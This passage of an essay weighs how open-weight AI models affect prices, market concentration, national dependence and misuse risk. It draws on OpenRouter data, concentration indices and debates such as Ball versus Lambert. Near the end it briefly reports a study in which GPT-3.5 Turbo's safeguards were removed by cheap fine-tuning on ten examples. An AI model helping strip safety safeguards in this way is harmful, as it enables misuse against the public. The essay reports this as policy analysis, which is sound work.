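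In practice, closed developers rarely respond to competition by cutting the price of a model already on sale. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026, almost entirely because better models came out. The prices of existing models hardly moved, but a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its first month on sale, and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals, both open and closed, took about four-fifths of the lost share.

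They also estimated how much pressure an open-weight alternative adds. In their model, even if every closed developer stopped improving, each would lose share to the open alternative at a yearly rate of

θ × s₀ × g

Here θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, s₀ is the open alternative's share of the market, and g is how fast the frontier advances. With estimates of 2.74, 0.19 and 1.03, the rate is a little over 0.5, which means a closed developer would lose about 41% of its share in a year. The capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved between early 2024 and May 2026. In the model, narrowing the gap by that much raises the open alternative's share from 0.19 to 0.39. This doubles the rate, and closed developers would then lose about two-thirds of their share in a year.

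This calculation is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement of what open models have done. The 0.19 is the measured share of free services, small models that nobody had benchmarked and other rarely used models. The calculation treats all of these as one open-weight alternative, but counts well-known open models such as DeepSeek's among the competitors. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models by changing one line of code, which is much faster than a bank with a negotiated contract would move.

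Still, the figures suggest that closed developers have little time to earn back the cost of a model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu calculate that a frontier model must reach annualised revenue of $0.3 billion to $3 billion within about a month of launch to repay its training run. The leaders can sustain this because each model helps them build the next. A developer's lead in capability shrinks by only about 40% to 50% a year, far more slowly than the revenue share of any one model. A strong open-weight rival would therefore do most harm to a closed developer that had stopped releasing new models.

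If an open-weight model comes out four months after the closed model it matches, about half of the closed model's revenue share has already gone to newer models. One that comes out after 64 days, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, takes customers while the closed model is still selling well.

### How much customers save

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that there is little research on how advanced open-weight models affect the economy. The best-known estimate is from the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who also used OpenRouter's data. Nagle's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) reports that closed models had about 80% of the use and 96% of the revenue, and cost six times as much as open ones on average. Open models typically reached at least 90% of closed models' performance on benchmarks.

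Nagle and Yue simulated what would happen if every user chose the best model on price and measured performance alone. They estimated that users worldwide would save $24.8 billion a year (with a range of $20 billion to $48 billion), about 70% of their spending. Nagle attributes the missed savings to the trouble of switching, trust in familiar brands, poor information, and the contractual assurances that closed developers offer.

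The $24.8 billion saving is hypothetical. The estimate also treats two models with the same benchmark scores as equally good, although open models have tended to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Part of the supposed waste may therefore be a fair price for quality that the benchmarks don't measure. Nagle is also the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

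A smaller figure from the same work is closer to what open models actually saved people in 2025. Without them, users would have had to spend between $350 million and $1.23 billion more. That is 1% to 3.5% of total spending, which was roughly $35 billion, judging by Nagle's 70% figure. The saving is probably larger now, since Chinese open-weight models alone accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter by July 2026, according to Akimitsu.

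The savings could also be temporary. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness to a developer cover less than half of its short-term cost. Developers must therefore expect a later return, and if they stop expecting one, customers will lose their cheap alternative to the next closed model.

### Who could run a frontier model

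Kimi K3 needs at least 18 large processors just to hold its weights, so most people who use a model of that size will rent it from a host. Longpre and colleagues found a similar divide among people who download models. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 0.8 billion parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of well-equipped users moved to very large models, while most people's hardware barely improved.

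How much this reduces concentration depends on how the open model's use is divided among hosts. In the example, ten equal hosts brought the index down to 1,952, but if two big cloud companies shared the use, it would be 2,312. Akimitsu puts the index for cloud infrastructure at 1,410, and the three largest companies have 63% of the market. Even so, a customer of a hosted open model is in a better position than a customer of a closed one, because they can take the same model to another host if the price rises, and nobody can withdraw the model.

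### Ball's objection and Lambert's answer

Lower profits for closed developers could also slow the development of AI. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and personally supports open models, made this argument after Kimi K3 came out. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and was surprised that people who want AI to advance as fast as possible are so keen on them.

In an Interconnects essay on Moonshot AI's model, Lambert replied that Ball was right and that this was welcome. Lambert says open models slow the frontier because closed developers earn less to reinvest, and investors provide less money when they expect smaller long-run profits. But Lambert thinks open models speed up the spread of AI through the economy, because they make a given level of ability cheaper and let businesses adapt it to their own work. Slower progress at the frontier would also give people more time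 to deal with new capabilities, and more organisations would have a say in what happens. Lambert doesn't expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the world's most valuable companies.

The research on OpenRouter supports Ball's mechanism. In Zhang, Zhang and Xu's economic model, closed developers already invest less than would be best for everyone, because customers get much of the benefit of a better AI model without paying for it. When open models catch up, this shortfall grows, but customers also gain the equivalent of between 18% and 49% of the market's annual revenue. The economic model includes only profits and customers' gains, so it excludes accidents, misuse and political power, which are most of the reason Lambert welcomes a slower frontier.

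Ball and Lambert therefore agree about the economics but disagree about whether faster progress at the frontier is good. Ball's point should worry people who think the main danger is delay in curing diseases and reassure those who think safety research is too far behind.

It is too early to see the effect in spending, because companies sign data-centre contracts well in advance. Slower investment could also hurt open developers, who save money by following ideas that closed developers have already tested.

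### If open developers specialise

If open developers gave up on the frontier, only two or three closed companies would have the strongest systems, and a concentration index for the whole market might not show it. Suppose routine work makes up 70% of all use, and open mid-sized models take half of that work through ten hosts of equal size. The three closed developers split all remaining use in the same proportions as before.

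| Market | HHI |
|---|---|
| Routine work | 1,200 |
| Work that needs a frontier model | 3,800 |
| Both together | 1,728 |

The combined figure is below 1,800, the threshold authorities use for a highly concentrated market, although the market for the hardest work hasn't changed. Akimitsu makes the general point that an index is misleading when it covers things that can't replace each other. A company that needs an agent to work on a software project for a week can't use fifty models that summarise tickets instead.

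Closed developers would also keep more freedom to set prices for that work. Aubakirova and colleagues found only a weak relationship between price and use on OpenRouter. Closed models tended to be used for valuable tasks and open models for cheap, high-volume ones. If no open model were close behind, a closed developer could charge nearly the full value of a job that only its model could do.

In some fields, specialists would be fairly safe from competition with frontier models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu measured how quickly frontier models lose users in twelve kinds of work. Their share halved in nine weeks in programming and in 22 weeks in legal work, but didn't fall in translation. In 2026, models more than a year old handled 12% of translation but only 0.2% of programming. A developer with a good translation model can therefore expect customers to keep using it for longer, but the same is true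 of a closed developer that already has those customers.

Users of specialised models would still depend on developers for better ones. A hospital can keep a model it has downloaded indefinitely, but the model's developer may be unable to make a better one without a larger open model to learn from. After a few years, the hospital could have to choose between an old model it controls and a much better one it can only rent.

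### The mixed case

The market in December 2026 was a mix of the two paths. Closed models led on long and difficult tasks, large open-weight models a few months behind them did much of the ordinary work, and small open-weight models ran on people's own machines. Fogelson and colleagues expect a similar mix to last, with "concentration in some areas; diffusion in others", depending on whether extra capability stays valuable in a given field.

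Each new ability then belongs to a few companies for a while and to almost everyone later. The delay matters most when those who have the ability first can use it to get further ahead, as a military hacking unit or an AI developer using its own models for research might. In a mixed market, who has the strongest capability is therefore a more serious worry than market share. It is also harder to measure, because the owners of the strongest models may not have released or sold them.

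### If the open frontier rests on a few Chinese companies

Anyone can use the open models nearest the frontier, but most of them come from China. Use on OpenRouter in July 2026 was fairly dispersed across companies, with a concentration index of 1,149. It was much more concentrated by country, with Chinese developers at about 66% and American developers at 33%, which gives an index of about 5,400. Akimitsu finds a similar pattern among the producers of notable new models. The index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models from part of the year.

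Companies in one country can all stop publishing models at once if their government tells them to. Beijing couldn't take back a model that people have already downloaded, the way a closed developer can cut off its customers, but it could keep them from getting the next one. An American company running Kimi K3.1 Pro would be unaffected at first but would fall further behind with each closed release.

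The damage would depend on how good the next-best open models were. If all Chinese open-weight models had vanished on 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo would probably have become the leading open-weight model, and the lag would have grown from about three months to almost six. That would have been a real loss, but open-weight AI would have survived. The loss would be greater if American companies became less willing to publish their models once they had no Chinese rivals to keep up with. This seems plausible, since Alibaba did not promise to open its largest model until K3 came out.

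Lambert wants the best models to keep coming from American companies, so that the United States can shape the technology and its values. A government in Brazil or Kenya may instead want open models from both the United States and China, so that it doesn't have to depend on either. If one country stopped releasing them, the other would have more power over everyone else.

### Whether openness weakens the largest companies

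Some critics think that open models do little to reduce concentration in any case. Widder, West and Whittaker argued this in *Open (For Business)* (2023), which Nature published the following year as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They looked at what it takes to build and use an AI system, including data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They acknowledge that publishing a model has real benefits, because people can inspect it, reuse it and build on it. But they conclude that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power, because a few large companies still control most of the other resources. They add that large companies have long used open-source software for their own ends, and that talk of "open" AI can help these companies fend off regulation.

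Their argument is strongest on inputs. In Akimitsu's figures for the supply chain, concentration rises steeply from the models down to the machines that make the chips. The figures are for 2025, except those for model use.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models (July 2026) | 19% (one company) | 1,149 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
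| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| AI processors | 86% (one company) | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

(Akimitsu gives only the leading share for AI processors. The index must be at least 86², or 7,396, whatever the other suppliers have.)

An open-weight model needs chips and data centres as much as a closed one does. If customers save money on models and spend it on running more of them, part of the saving goes to chipmakers and cloud companies. This is partly why Nvidia and Amazon publish models, broadly as Widder, West and Whittaker would expect.

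One reply is that this concentration has nothing to do with openness. ASML would be the only maker of its machines even if every model were closed. Akimitsu argues that competition law can't do much about these suppliers, because most are abroad, and that governments have to rely on export controls and on subsidies for new capacity. Widder and colleagues could accept all of this, since they claim only that openness isn't enough.

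Another reply is that they wrote when Meta was the main supplier of strong open models, so in 2023 it was reasonable to see open-weight AI as a sideline of big technology companies. Since then a start-up, Moonshot AI, has released models closer to the frontier than anything from Meta or Amazon. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models from companies of all kinds fell from about 70% before 2023 to 37% in 2025. But download figures show who made or repackaged a model, not whose machines it runs on.

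The evidence on prices is a better reply to Widder, West and Whittaker. Open models have made it harder for closed developers to keep customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic took the threat seriously enough to lobby for restrictions. This competition weakens their hold on customers but leaves control of chips and data centres unchanged. Widder, West and Whittaker are therefore probably right about inputs but too pessimistic about market share.

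For countries with little computing power, both sides are partly right. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that anyone can rent, and that only 30 of those countries have regions with AI processors. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. A government elsewhere can't train a frontier model, but it can download one and adapt it to its own language and laws. Gomes calls this one of the main ways for poorer countries to get AI of their own. They would still depend on foreign chips and on foreign developers to release new models.

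### The cost of dispersal

Wider access to powerful models also gives more people the chance to misuse them. If 10,000 organisations could run a dangerous model without safeguards, and each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster with it in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%. If only three companies had the model, and each had a 1% chance of a disaster that year through theft, a rogue employee or its own bad judgement, the chance of at least one would be about 3%.

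Nobody knows the real numbers, and different ones could easily reverse the comparison. If each of the three companies had a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 14%, and concentration would be more dangerous. Lambert writes that any one company is very likely to have trouble controlling such an important technology safely. The example also leaves out how the 10,000 organisations could defend themselves with the same model, and the harm a company or government could do by abusing a monopoly, even without an accident.

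Specialisation would reduce the danger from open models but wouldn't remove it. Small models tend to catch up with old frontier models, so a dangerous ability could still reach the public, just later. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if abilities spread this way, regulators would have to get many people to comply or enforce rules through the hardware.

Gomes argues that restricting open models might make things worse, because people who couldn't get them legally would turn to unofficial copies, foreign services or smuggled chips, where nobody can watch what they do. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their organisation had banned. Those tools were public AI services, so the survey is only indirect evidence that people would get around restrictions on downloaded models.

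Closed models can be tampered with too. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could fix or withdraw that service, while an open developer can't fix or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

Gomes would instead leave models open and build checks into the processors, so that a chip could provide proof of what it was running or block large jobs that nobody had approved. This would take years, because the chips already in use lack these checks. It would also work only because few companies make advanced chips, so dispersing AI safely would depend on the most concentrated part of the industry. Whoever set the rules for those chips would have some control over every model, open or closed.
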